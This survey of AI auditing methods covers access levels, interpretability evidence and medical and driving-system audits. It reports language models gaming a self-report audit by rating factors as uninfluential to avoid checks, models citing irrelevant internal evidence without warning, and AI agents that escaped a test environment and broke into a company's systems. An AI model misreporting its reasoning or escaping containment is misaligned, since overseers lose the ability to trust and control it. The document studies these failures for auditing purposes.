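Yoo (2026), in *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, tested whether a language model writes better audit reports when it receives evidence from inside another model. Each report had to identify what a passage of AI law or policy requires and of whom, and cite evidence for each point. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small language model, wrote reports on 60 passages from 11 documents, each under ten evidence conditions, for a total of 600 reports.

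In one condition, the model that wrote the report received notes on the text, made up of sentences that a program had selected by keyword. In others, it received internal evidence from Gemma 2 2B, an even smaller model that had processed the same passage. This evidence included sparse autoencoder features with readable labels and lists of the words that Gemma's middle layers favoured. As a control, Yoo also gave the report-writing model internal evidence from a different passage, without telling it about the mismatch.

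To check the results, five reviewers first wrote reference briefs from the passages alone, then scored 240 reports from four of the conditions on a scale of 1 to 5. Higher scores are better except for misuse, which measures whether a report overreads, overcites or relies on irrelevant internal evidence.

| Evidence supplied with the passage | Correctness | Grounding in the passage | Usefulness | Misuse |
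|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes on the text | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Internal evidence | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Both | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |
| Internal evidence from another passage | 3.63 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.00 |

Reports with internal evidence cited 10.13 items on average, compared with 3.87 for reports with notes on the text. But they were less well grounded for 53 of the 60 passages. Reports with evidence from the wrong passage cited almost as many items, 9.65 on average, so the number of citations does not indicate whether they are relevant.

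The fall in grounding is a better sign of harm than the misuse scores, because reports written without internal evidence could hardly misuse it. Supplying both kinds of evidence gave the most useful reports, perhaps because the notes kept the model focused on the passage. However, the combined evidence averaged about 23 items, compared with about 3 for the notes alone, so Yoo could not separate the effect of combining them from that of supplying more material.

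Of the 60 reports with evidence from another passage, 39 scored at least 4 for both correctness and misuse. All 60 scored 5 for misuse, so these 39 are the reports that interpreted their passage well. The model could do this because it still had the passage. Only 3 of the 39 warned that their evidence was weak. A reviewer who checked the conclusions but not the citations would have accepted most of the 39 without noticing that the evidence came from another passage.

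The model's citations seem to have depended on how readable the evidence was. It cited 93.2% of the autoencoder features when they came from the right passage and 95.9% when they came from the wrong one. Labels such as "transparency" and "accountability" fit almost any document about AI policy. Yoo also ran a separate activation patching test on Gemma, using questions with two possible answers. Patching had a clear effect on questions about how binding a rule was, but only at the end of the prompt and in a few layers, and the effect disappeared under a different style of prompt. It had no clear effect anywhere on questions about who held authority. The causal evidence was thus much narrower than the labels the reports cited.

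These results come from two small models and a policy-reading task in which the passage already contains the answer, so information about how Gemma processed the passage was never essential. An audit of a fracture detector examines the model itself, and its activations could give the auditor information that no document contains. Yoo did not test whether the mismatched evidence would fool human auditors. In a check of 20 passages, the reviewers agreed only weakly on correctness, with a weighted kappa of 0.25 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but much better on misuse, at 0.88.

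Auditors could easily reuse this control. Before relying on a reviewer's reading of heat maps, they could give the reviewer some maps that belong to other patients' X-rays. If the reviewer reaches the same conclusions with the wrong maps, the conclusions did not depend on the maps.

### The dispute over access

The marker test requires only black-box access, which fits the view of Liu and colleagues that running a model on new cases provides most of the benefit of seeing inside it. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) disagree in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. A system has too many possible inputs to test them all, so an auditor has to guess which ones matter and will tend to miss unusual failures. An auditor who sees only the final output of a legal assistant cannot tell whether the language model behaved well or a filter caught its mistake. A developer who knows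 the test cases can also correct the outputs for those cases without fixing the underlying fault.

With white-box access, an auditor can use gradients to search for inputs that cause failures, examine activations, and retrain the model slightly to see whether it has hidden harmful abilities. Casper and colleagues also want "outside-the-box" access to training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. In the invented case, an auditor could have found the problem before anyone made a heat map, from records showing that most fractures came from a hospital with its own style of marker. Liu and colleagues consider access to the full training data a low priority, partly because errors on training data are a poor guide to errors in use, but they want developers to provide datasheets.

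Liu and colleagues write about medical devices with one task and a fairly standard kind of input, while Casper and colleagues write about AI systems in general, including language models that can do many things nobody has listed. Their disagreement also narrows once an auditor has a specific hypothesis. Black-box access is enough to test whether a marker changes a diagnosis, but the auditor may have come to suspect the marker through internal access or training records.

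Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, regard black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and leave open which contexts require more access. One advantage they cite is that black-box results are certain to reflect how the system behaves in practice, though this holds only if the answers come from the deployed system.

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much access helps an auditor. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors on three tasks, varying how much of the audited model each network could access, how many queries it could make, and how large it was.

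In the first task, the auditor estimated how much a classifier's average predictions differed between two groups of people. More queries and a larger auditing network helped more than deeper access. In the second, the auditor had to detect when a developer had passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another. Access was decisive here, and the layers nearest the input helped most. In the third, the auditor had to detect lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Access to one hidden layer was crucial, but further layers added little. More access did not always help the auditor detect kinds of lies it had not trained on.

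This supports Liu and colleagues when the auditor has to estimate a rate, as in the marker test, and Casper and colleagues when the auditor cannot trust the answers. The evidence is limited because the first two tasks used small classifiers that the researchers had built. The auditing networks also learned from examples with known answers, including more than a thousand classifiers whose group differences the researchers had already calculated. Real auditors seldom have such examples. Goyal and colleagues describe their scores as a lower bound, since a better method might score higher with the same resources.

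The audited organisation often decides how much access to give. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) states that a regulator who investigates after an incident typically needs the model holder's cooperation for anything beyond black-box access. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) reports that competition is making many companies more secretive about their models and data. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that developers decide what access outsiders get to the most advanced systems. It predicts that deeper access will become more important as auditors reach the limits of black-box analysis.

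Casper and colleagues argue that readers need to know an auditor's access and methods to interpret the results, so a finding should state any restrictions on them. Goyal and colleagues give a recent example of such restrictions. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, over six days at OpenAI's offices. They had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI remove non-public information from their report.

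### Who should compute the explanation

The auditor should compute the explanation whenever access allows, using inputs the auditor selected and the version of the model that people will use. The developer does not have to hand over the weights, even for methods that need the model's internals. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which the auditor can run any analysis on the model indirectly but cannot copy its parameters. This would address much of Liu and colleagues' concern about intellectual property.

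An audited party can make explanations misleading. Popoola and Sheppard conclude that explanations produced after training cannot certify that a model's reasoning is fair.

If only the developer can run a method, the auditor can still limit the developer's choices. The developer should commit to the method, baseline, settings and model version before learning which X-rays the auditor has picked. If the developer supplied maps earlier, the auditor can watch it recompute a random sample of them. The auditor can also submit the same X-rays to the product in use and compare the predictions, which gives some assurance that the maps describe the right model. These checks don't establish that the maps are faithful, so the auditor still has to remove the marker and count how many predictions flip.

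### Checking factors that an explanation leaves out

An auditor who can run only a limited number of tests will naturally start with the factors an explanation presents as important. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this gives whoever writes the explanation a reason to leave factors out.

In their set-up, a language model answers a question and rates the influence of each factor in it from 0 to 1. To check a factor, the auditor changes it $n$ times, usually three, and records how often the answer changes. The penalty is the squared gap between the rating and the measured share. If changing the factor alters the answer with probability $\Delta$ and the model reports $r$, the expected penalty for a checked factor is

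$$(r - \Delta)^2 + \frac{\Delta(1-\Delta)}{n}$$

An honest rating makes the first term zero. The second term is random error from using only a few changes, and it adds to an honest model's penalty too. If the auditor checks factors in proportion to their ratings, a model that rates every factor 0 is never checked and receives no penalty.

For example, suppose that changing either fever or low oxygen alters a triage model's answer half the time, and the auditor makes one check per patient. Honest ratings of 0.5 for both signs incur an average penalty of 0.083, while two ratings of zero incur none. Zhang and colleagues propose a mixed rule, under which the auditor reserves a share of the checks for factors chosen regardless of their ratings. A zero rating incurs a penalty of 0.333 when the auditor checks it. If the auditor reserves a quarter of the checks, two zeros therefore incur the same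 average penalty as honest ratings, and if the auditor reserves more, they incur a larger one.

Zhang and colleagues found that a smaller reserve was usually enough. They measured how much factors influenced the answers of five commercial models, using 200 questions from each of four test sets. They then calculated how a reporter that only maximized its score would report those measurements. It falsely reported 36.9% of factors as having no influence when checks followed the ratings, but reported every factor truthfully when checks ignored them. With 10% of the checks reserved, about 98% of its reports were truthful, without any increase in the total number of checks.

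A 10% reserve is not enough for every audit. In the triage example, the penalty for two zeros would still be only 0.033, less than the penalty for honest answers. The reserve probably worked better in the study because many measured influences were close to 0 or 1, where the random error is small. An auditor can also reduce the error by changing each factor more times. With nine changes instead of three, the break-even share in the triage example falls from 25% to 10%.

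When Zhang and colleagues showed the language models the expected reward for each possible report, the models almost always picked the report with the highest reward, whether or not it was honest. They adapted much less when they had only a description of the audit rule. A developer preparing documents for an audit might work out the incentive more easily. Omissions also occur without any strategy. In one question from a test of social bias, a model's ratings gave a person's identity no weight, although changing the identity changed the answer. An auditor who followed the ratings would not have checked the effect of identity.

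The method changes one factor at a time, so it can miss factors that matter only in combination, whichever rule the auditor follows. In the marker audit, the auditor could use most of the edits on the bright corner and the rest on randomly chosen dark regions of the heat map, pairs of regions, and the contrast and sharpness of the whole image. The developer should not learn in advance which of these the auditor will test.

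## Auditing medical diagnosis systems

In *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system*, Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues (2022) audited a real fracture detector. It outperformed radiologists by the usual measure, and the researchers looked for ways it could still harm patients. Unlike the auditor in the invented marker audit, they did not start with a suspicion to test.

### The hip fracture detector

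The detector is meant to reduce unnecessary scans and speed up surgery. For up to 10% of patients with a suspected hip fracture, the first X-ray is inconclusive and doctors order further scans, which reveal a fracture in only about a third of these patients. Oakden-Rayner and several of her co-authors had built the detector, so this was an internal audit. They had trained it on 45,786 X-rays of single hips from the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia.

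Oakden-Rayner and colleagues first compared the detector with five radiologists on 400 X-rays from the same hospital, half of which showed fractures. The detector's AUROC was 0.994 and the radiologists' was 0.969. The detector missed 9 of the 200 fractures and raised one false alarm. The comparison put the radiologists at some disadvantage because they saw no notes about the patients. They could also answer that a fracture was likely but needed further imaging, and the main analysis did not count this answer as a detection. Counting those answers as positive raised the radiologists' AUROC to 0.985.

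The auditors found the first serious problem when they ran the detector, unchanged, on 81 X-rays from Stanford University Medical Center. The detector gives each X-ray a score and reports a fracture if the score is at least 0.62. At Stanford it still ranked fractured hips above healthy ones very well, with an AUROC of 0.980, but it missed 10 of the 40 fractures because they scored below 0.62. Its sensitivity was 75%, compared with 95.5% in Adelaide, and the auditors concluded that this would make it unusable at Stanford. With so few fractures, the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 86%.

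Lowering the threshold to 0.0001 brought the sensitivity back to about 97% but produced false alarms on 12% of healthy hips. The auditors picked that threshold after seeing the results for the same 81 X-rays, so a hospital would need to confirm it on new ones. A heat map could not have revealed this fault, because it shows which parts of the image the detector used, and the fault lay in how the detector's scores became diagnoses.

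The auditors also divided the 400 Adelaide X-rays into subgroups. The table gives the AUROC by displacement, which is how far the broken pieces of bone have moved apart.

| Displacement | Fractures | Detector | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtle | 9 | 0.964 | 0.982 |
| Mild | 61 | 0.998 | 0.969 |
| Moderate | 56 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Severe | 74 | 1.000 | 0.946 |

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues saw nothing obviously abnormal in these results, and nine cases are too few to establish a difference. But subtle fractures are the only subgroup they report in which the radiologists did better than the detector, and subtlety is the main reason doctors miss fractures on a first X-ray. An auditor who took the detector's intended use seriously would want to see results on many more subtle fractures before accepting that it reduces missed diagnoses.

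### What error review and saliency maps added

A radiologist then examined all ten errors. Hips with abnormal bones or joints seemed too common among them, so the auditors searched the 400 X-rays for every such case. They found six, with either severe deformities of the ball of the hip joint or signs of Paget's disease, a disorder of bone growth and repair. The detector was wrong about 3 of the 6, compared with 7 of the other 394. The 95% confidence interval for the error rate in the group of six is about 12% to 88%, and the auditors had chosen the group because of its errors. They treat the result as a danger to investigate further.

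Saliency maps helped explain another error, in which the detector missed a badly displaced fracture that a doctor would have found easy to see. The detector's Grad-CAM maps tended to be bright along the inner edge of the neck of the thigh bone, which forms part of a curve called Shenton's line that radiologists check for breaks. The maps seldom highlighted the outer edge, even when it was clearly broken and the detector had correctly reported a fracture. In the missed case, the outer edge was broken but the inner edge could still look like part of an unbroken Shenton's line, which may be why the detector missed the fracture.

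The maps suggested a cause for the missed fracture, but the auditors say a single error cannot confirm it. Grad-CAM maps are coarse and omit evidence against a class, so a dark outer edge does not prove that the detector ignores that edge. The threshold may also have contributed to the miss. An AUROC of 1.000 for moderately and severely displaced fractures means that the detector scored nearly all of them above nearly every healthy hip. The missed fracture therefore probably scored above most healthy hips but below the 0.62 threshold. An auditor could test the Shenton's line explanation by collecting displaced fractures with and without an intact-looking inner edge and comparing the detector's scores for the two groups.

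Each hospital that adopts the detector would have to choose its own threshold using local X-rays. For deformed hips, Liu and colleagues propose further monitoring and, if more cases confirm the problem, excluding these hips from the detector's intended use. Exclusion would only work if staff can recognise the deformity before the detector processes the X-ray, and it would deny those patients any benefit from the detector. The detector already excludes hips with metal implants, which made up more than a quarter of the Adelaide archive (18,981 of 69,344 hips), and none of the accuracy figures apply to them. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues planned a randomised trial in a clinical setting as the next step.

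The error review could not identify correct answers that the detector reached through shortcuts. Such shortcuts are possible in this task. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, had already described a model that used facts about the patient and the hospital's procedures. The high AUROC at Stanford is some evidence that the Adelaide detector does not depend on local hospital practices, but it is not conclusive because the same shortcut can work in both hospitals.

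### Shortcuts in COVID-19 detectors

DeGrave and colleagues looked for such shortcuts in COVID-19 detectors that they trained themselves, following the approach of recent publications. Their first dataset combined 408 X-rays from scientific articles and websites, most of them of COVID-19 patients, with 112,120 X-rays of patients without COVID-19 at a single US hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources would therefore predict the diagnosis. Joseph Janizek, one of the lead authors, explained in an article by the Allen School (2021), the University of Washington's computer science school, that a system trained on such data can learn to recognise datasets instead of disease.

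The second dataset seemed safer because its 97,866 X-rays all came from one region and were published by one research team. DeGrave and colleagues tested each detector on new X-rays from its own dataset and then on the other dataset. The table gives the AUROC from the study's 2020 preprint. The journal version appeared the following year.

| Training data | Same dataset | Other dataset |
|---|---|---|
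| Articles, websites and one US hospital | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Hospitals in one region | 0.995 | 0.70 |

The first detector lost about half of its advantage over chance and the second lost about 60%. Using a single region had not helped. DeGrave and colleagues also ruled out some benign explanations for the drop. Simpler models showed the same drop, so the size of the network did not cause it. The drop also persisted when the researchers counted only X-rays on which a radiologist had noted visible signs of the disease. They checked this because some patients with a positive laboratory test have no such signs, which could make the second dataset harder.

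The external test revealed a problem, and the explanations helped identify it. Saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted side markers, arrows, the edges of the image and the diaphragm. DeGrave and colleagues then trained a second kind of network to make COVID-19 images look like healthy ones and vice versa. This network changed the cloudiness of the lungs, a real sign of the disease, but also added or removed side markers and altered the image borders.

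To check whether the detectors used the markers, the researchers swapped them between a positive and a negative X-ray. As a control, they swapped random patches of the same size. With the negative image's marker, the positive image's log odds of COVID-19 fell from 10.00 to 4.37, a significantly larger change than random patches produced. Log odds convert to a probability by

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\text{log odds}}}$$

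so the odds fell by a factor of about 280, while the probability fell only from 99.995% to 98.8%. The detector would still have reported COVID-19. An auditor who counted only changed diagnoses, as in the invented marker audit, would have recorded no effect for this X-ray. Auditors should therefore record the scores as well as the diagnoses. Moving the shoulders towards the top of the image also raised the predicted odds, although a patient's position has nothing to do with the disease.

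Even the external figures may be too high. DeGrave and colleagues give the example of a detector that can tell a patient's sex from an X-ray. If COVID-19 is more common in one sex in both datasets, the detector gains accuracy on both without detecting any sign of the disease.

### Comparing heat maps with radiologists' markings

Researchers often score a heat map by how well it matches the region a radiologist marked as diseased. One common measure is the area the two regions share, divided by the total area they cover together. If a radiologist marks 100 squares of a grid and the map highlights 80, of which 60 fall inside the marking, the score is 60/120, or 0.5.

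A score for agreement with a radiologist's marking measures plausibility, because the marking would be the same whichever model was being audited. In the hip fracture audit, bright patches along Shenton's line would have reassured a radiologist, but they became the main clue to an error.

If a developer claims that its heat maps show doctors where a fracture is, the right test is to compare the maps with markings of confirmed fracture sites. A good match would support using the maps to direct doctors to fractures.

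Neither comparison helps much with a feature that has no location, such as the overall colour of a photograph. This problem comes up constantly with skin cancer classifiers, because a mole's colour, texture and pattern occupy the same pixels.

### Five skin cancer classifiers

DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023) used counterfactual images to audit five classifiers that distinguish melanoma from harmless lookalikes. Their paper is *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, and the journal version is *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023). DeepDerm and ModelDerm came from academic research, and Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection (SSCD) were smartphone apps. The fifth, SIIM-ISIC, was a smaller version of the model that won a 2020 competition.

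The auditors had white-box access to all five classifiers. For the two apps, they extracted the networks' weights from the Android installation files. Developers of other prominent classifiers refused to share their full models, so the audit did not cover them. None of the five performed satisfactorily on a set of 282 biopsy-confirmed images that their developers could not have used for training.

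To make the counterfactuals, the auditors trained a generator, a network that alters a photograph until the classifier gives a chosen score. Training minimised a weighted sum of three penalties:

$$L = \lambda_1 L_{\text{real}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{same}} + \lambda_3 L_{\text{target}}$$

The first penalty rises when another network can distinguish the altered image from a real photograph. The second rises when the generator cannot turn the altered image back into the original, which discourages it from discarding details. The third rises as the classifier's score moves away from the target. Earlier versions of the method compared each altered image only with real images that had received a similar score. The generator could then reduce the first penalty by adding features typical of melanoma photographs, even if the classifier did not use those features. DeGrave and colleagues compared altered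 images with real photographs of every kind to prevent this.

They trained ten generators, one for each of five classifiers on each of two image collections. One collection had 20,260 images taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument that shows deeper layers of the skin, and the other had 889 ordinary clinical photographs. The generator made two versions of each original image, one that the classifier scored as benign and one that it scored as malignant. Comparing these two versions reduces the risk of mistaking a change that the generator makes to every image for a sign of malignancy.

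Two dermatologists then independently examined thousands of images. They did not know which version the classifier had classified as malignant, and the software shuffled the order. For each pair, they said which image looked more like melanoma and described the differences in their own words. These descriptions were harder to count than a fixed list of features would have been, but they let the dermatologists report differences the auditors had not anticipated. The table summarises some of the main differences.

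| Feature | Effect on the classifiers | Medical relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | Towards melanoma, except for ModelDerm on dermatoscope images | Recognised sign |
| Irregular pigment network | Towards melanoma for DeepDerm, Scanoma and SSCD | Recognised sign |
| Blue-white veil over the lesion | Towards melanoma, most clearly for SIIM-ISIC | Recognised sign |
| Brown spots on nearby skin | Varies by classifier | May reflect age or sun exposure, but absent from diagnostic guidelines |
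| Hair on nearby skin | Usually towards benign on dermatoscope images | May hint at the part of the body |
| Pinker image | Varies by classifier | Probably lighting or camera settings |
| Darker nearby skin | Towards melanoma on clinical photographs | Lighting or skin tone |

The most troubling difference was darker skin, which was the second most common difference in the clinical photographs and appeared most often with SIIM-ISIC, whose training images showed only light skin. The auditors could not tell whether the classifiers responded to skin tone or to lighting, because the generators changed the two together. Relying on either could harm patients with dark skin, since manufacturers tend to tune cameras for light skin. Hair also worried the auditors. Roxana Daneshjou, one of the senior authors, told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that a classifier had wrongly linked hairiness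 with the likelihood of melanoma.

How often the dermatologists noted a feature is only a rough guide to its importance, because they may miss a subtle change that strongly affects the score and always note an obvious one that hardly affects it. They also saw only pairs that had passed a quality check. The check removed images with visible flaws and those that did not change the classifier's output, so the results describe only the cases in which the generator worked.

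Agreement with the dermatologists did not indicate accuracy either. Scanoma's choices of the more malignant image matched theirs best, but other classifiers were better at detecting melanoma.

### Checking the generated images

Ideally, an auditor would confirm each finding by changing one feature in a real photograph and rerunning the classifier. DeGrave and colleagues could do this only for colour, because no reliable method existed for adding or removing a pigment network without changing anything else. They shifted the colour of all 20,260 dermatoscope images by set amounts. As the counterfactuals had suggested, making an image pinker moved DeepDerm's output towards benign and Scanoma's towards malignant. The largest average change was a drop of 0.17 in DeepDerm's output, on a scale from 0 to 1.

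This is strong evidence about colour, and it gives some reason to trust the generators on the other features. But for hair, skin grooves and pigment networks, the audit relies on images in which several things changed at once. An auditor could check hair fairly easily by photographing the same moles before and after shaving.

Later studies have tried other checks. *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* describes altering images of tumour tissue to change a classifier's prediction, and reports that three independent classifiers responded in the same direction. This makes it unlikely that the alterations exploit a quirk of one network. However, the researchers trained all three on the same collection of colorectal cancer images. If the audited classifier was also trained on that collection, all four could share a shortcut.

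*Development and validation of an AI algorithm* describes counterfactual retinal scans that add signs of disease to a healthy eye while preserving its pattern of blood vessels. Experts found the images realistic, but this alone does not show that the classifier relied on every visible change.

### Turning single maps into a population test

Both DeGrave studies depended on people noticing and naming a difference, but people can't see some shortcuts. Networks can predict a patient's race or sex from scans in which doctors see no sign of either, and a diagnostic model could use the same hidden cues. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, propose a statistical test for such shortcuts called OSCAR (ordinal scoring correlations for attribution representations).

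OSCAR compares three models. The first is the model under audit. The second performs the same diagnosis but was trained on data in which the disease is about equally common in, for example, men and women. The third predicts the patient's sex from the same images. For every test image, OSCAR computes an attribution map for each model, divides it into regions and ranks the regions by average attribution. It then takes each region's median rank across the test set. If the audited model uses sex as a shortcut, its ranking should resemble the ranking from the model that predicts sex.

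Suppose the task is to detect fluid around the lungs, and the three models rank five regions as follows, with 1 the most important. The figures are invented.

| Region | Balanced model | Sex model | Audited model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base of left lung | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Base of right lung | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Heart | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Chest wall | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Shoulders | 5 | 2 | 5 |

The rank correlation between the audited model and the sex model is 0.3, which looks harmless. But the audited model also has a correlation of 0.3 with the balanced model, whose ranking is nearly the reverse of the sex model's, at −0.8. A partial correlation asks how closely two rankings agree after accounting for a third:

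$$\rho_{AS \cdot B} = \frac{\rho_{AS} - \rho_{AB}\,\rho_{SB}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{AB}^2)(1-\rho_{SB}^2)}} = \frac{0.3 - (0.3)(-0.8)}{\sqrt{(0.91)(0.36)}} \approx 0.94$$

Here $A$ is the audited model, $S$ the sex model and $B$ the balanced model. Where the audited model differs from the balanced one, it shifts strongly towards the regions that reveal sex, especially the chest wall. Five regions are far too few for a real test. OSCAR uses finer divisions and random permutations to estimate how often chance alone would produce such a correlation.

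Achara and colleagues tested OSCAR on chest X-rays, brain scans and photographs of faces. They report that the correlations rose when the shortcut was more strongly linked to the label in the training data, and stayed stable when they retrained the models or divided the images differently. Reducing the influence of the regions OSCAR identified also narrowed the accuracy gap for the worst-served group, which is better evidence than the correlations that the models relied on the shortcut.

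Achara and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational. The two models may rank the same region highly because it contains both a sign of the disease and a sign of the patient's sex. Any faults in the attribution method also affect the test, and averaging over a population can hide a rare failure such as the one involving the six abnormal hips in Adelaide. An auditor needs access to training data and a record of the attribute being tested to build the two comparison models. With that access, the auditor could use the same procedure to test for the hospital or the scanner instead of sex. The auditor could use a positive result to decide which regions to edit first.

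### What regulators ask for

Like auditors, regulators begin with the intended use. Liu and colleagues quote guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that asks developers to describe the condition a device will diagnose and the patients it is for. The labelling should include any differences related to gender, race or ethnicity. For the fracture detector, the description would have to exclude patients with metal implants. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues could not test for differences by race or ethnicity because they had no access to this data for their local patients.

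Borra, Dey and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, write that both the FDA's action plan for medical software that learns from data and the European Union's data protection law emphasise transparency, documentation and human oversight. A well-documented heat map can still misrepresent how the model reached its diagnosis. Borra and colleagues also describe the FDA's predetermined change control plans, in which a developer specifies future modifications to a device and how it will test them. Such a plan might cover resetting the fracture detector's threshold for each hospital. Without one, a substantial change to an approved system may send it back to the regulator, as Liu and colleagues note.

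In the UK, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) published proposals for a new framework on 10 September 2026. *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) has three chapters, on proportionate regulation throughout a product's life; responsibility and safe management across the health system; and trust, transparency and predictability. In the foreword, the commission's chairs, both doctors, call for evidence of a technology's benefits, safety profile and downstream consequences. They also report that patients and the public want human oversight and clear accountability. The saliency maps in the hip fracture audit contributed a little to a safety profile. The downstream consequences, such as whether patients reach surgery sooner, can be measured only once the system is used in hospitals.

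In their dermatology audit, DeGrave and colleagues also recommend that regulators check that a developer's test images resemble those the product will receive in use, with separate results for different cameras, lighting conditions and skin tones. This matters most for smartphone apps, whose users may photograph a mole in any light and have no doctor to question the result.

Monitoring a system after launch is harder than testing it beforehand, because hospitals do not confirm the true diagnosis in every case. Liu and colleagues suggest using weaker evidence, such as adverse event reports and user complaints, and stating its limits. They add that few hospitals measure how accurate their own doctors are at a given task, so the system's accuracy often cannot be compared with theirs. The Royal Australian and New Zealand College of Radiologists has recommended that each imaging department appoint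 a radiologist to audit its AI systems regularly. Without such an auditor, a hospital might discover that its fracture detector's threshold was badly set only when patients returned with missed fractures.

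## Auditing autonomous navigation systems

A car's decisions change what its cameras see next, whereas a fracture detector's diagnosis of one patient does not change the next patient's X-ray. If a driving planner brakes half a second late for a pedestrian, it has to make its next decision with the pedestrian closer and the car still moving fast. At 40 miles per hour a car covers about 18 metres a second, which leaves little time to correct a mistake.

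The chance of a mistake also grows over a drive, even if the error rate is small. A planner that makes ten decisions a second makes 600 a minute. If each had a 0.1% chance of being wrong, independently of the rest, about 45% of one-minute drives would contain a mistake. In practice, one mistake can make others more likely by putting the car in a situation that its training data hardly covered. An auditor therefore needs closed-loop tests, on a road or in a simulator, where the model's outputs affect its later inputs. In an open-loop test, the model responds to a recording, which its mistakes cannot change.

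### What attribution shows at each stage

Many driving systems work in three stages. Perception turns sensor data into a list of objects, prediction estimates where each object will go, and planning sets the car's path and speed.

Attribution can help auditors examine each stage separately. A heat map for a "pedestrian" score may show whether the detector responded to a person or to the painted crossing. Prediction models take in each object's past positions, its neighbours and the road layout, and Shapley values can divide a predicted speed among these inputs. They might suggest that only the slowing car alongside leads the model to predict that a cyclist will stop. A planner's inputs are often a short list of objects with predicted paths, so an auditor can delete one object and rerun the planner, which is a more direct test than attribution.

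Methods that need many model runs, such as LIME, are too slow to use while the car is moving. Auditors usually have to work from recordings, which is possible only if the car stored the inputs they need.

An attribution for one stage also takes the previous stage's output as given. If the perception stage classifies a walking woman as a stationary object, an attribution for the planner may correctly show that the car kept going because nothing in the planner's input was moving into its lane, but it will not reveal the perception error.

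### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its automated driving system killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used data recorded by the car to reconstruct the last few seconds before the crash, and published its report in 2019.

| Seconds before impact | What the system recorded |
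|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected her and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Unknown object, not moving |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switched several times between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | Bicycle, not moving |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle in the car's path, collision hazard |
| 0.2 | Began to slow down and sounded an alert |

Each time the software changed its classification of the pedestrian, it discarded her earlier positions when predicting her path. It therefore kept treating her as stationary or as travelling along the next lane, although she was walking steadily towards the car's lane. The design also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Once the system detected the emergency, it waited a second before acting, a delay Uber had added because of false alarms.

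An attribution heat map might have suggested why the classification kept changing, perhaps because the bicycle looked like part of a vehicle from some angles. It could not have revealed that the software discarded her earlier positions, because that was a rule in the software, not a response to the image. The investigators needed the event log and an account of how the software worked. The log recorded what happened, including the five seconds between detection and braking, whereas a heat map would have offered a hypothesis about why one model produced one output at one moment.

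According to the NTSB, Uber later replayed the crash with revised software, which began to brake more than four seconds before the original time of impact. Such replays are useful, but the revised software differed in several ways, so this one did not isolate the effect of keeping the pedestrian's earlier positions. The NTSB also found failings that no explanation of the model's outputs would have revealed. It gave the probable cause as the inattention of the safety driver, who had been looking at her phone, and criticised Uber's risk assessment and supervision of drivers.

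### Causal confusion and the brake light

Some newer planners replace the separate stages with a single network that learns by imitation. Developers record human drivers and train the network to predict the driver's action from the camera images and other inputs. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives an example of how this can fail. One network is trained on images of the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. An identical network is trained on the same images with the dashboard covered. Both predict the driver's actions well on recordings. On the road, the network trained with the dashboard covered brakes for pedestrians, but the other brakes only if the light is already on. This error, in which a network treats an effect of an action as its cause, is called causal confusion.

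The example is a thought experiment, but arithmetic shows why testing the network on a recording would not expose the fault. Suppose a recording has 1,000 frames and the driver brakes five times, for 20 frames each time. A network that brakes whenever the brake light was on in the latest frame would start one frame late and stop one frame late each time, making 10 errors in total and scoring 99%. On the road, the light comes on only when the network brakes, so the network would never start braking.

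A heat map of this network might highlight the dashboard light, which would be a useful warning. But in most frames where the driver is braking for a pedestrian, both the pedestrian and the light are visible, and a map that highlights both does not show whether the network would brake for the pedestrian alone. The auditor can settle this by editing the light in the frames. If the network brakes on an empty road when the light is painted on, and ignores a pedestrian when the light is painted out, it relies on the light. As a control, the auditor can paint over another part of the dashboard of the same size.

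De Haan and colleagues describe a different intervention, on the human driver. In the notation of causal inference, training on recordings estimates $p(A \mid X)$, the probability of action $A$ when someone observes the state $X$. A safe planner needs $p(A \mid do(X))$, the probability of that action when someone sets the state. Switching the dashboard light on by hand would not make a human brake, so the light is not a cause of the driver's action. Intervening on the driver therefore shows what the network ought to rely on, whereas editing the network's input shows what it does rely on. The driver's response is obvious without an experiment for a dashboard light, but may be less clear for something like the movement of a car two lanes away.

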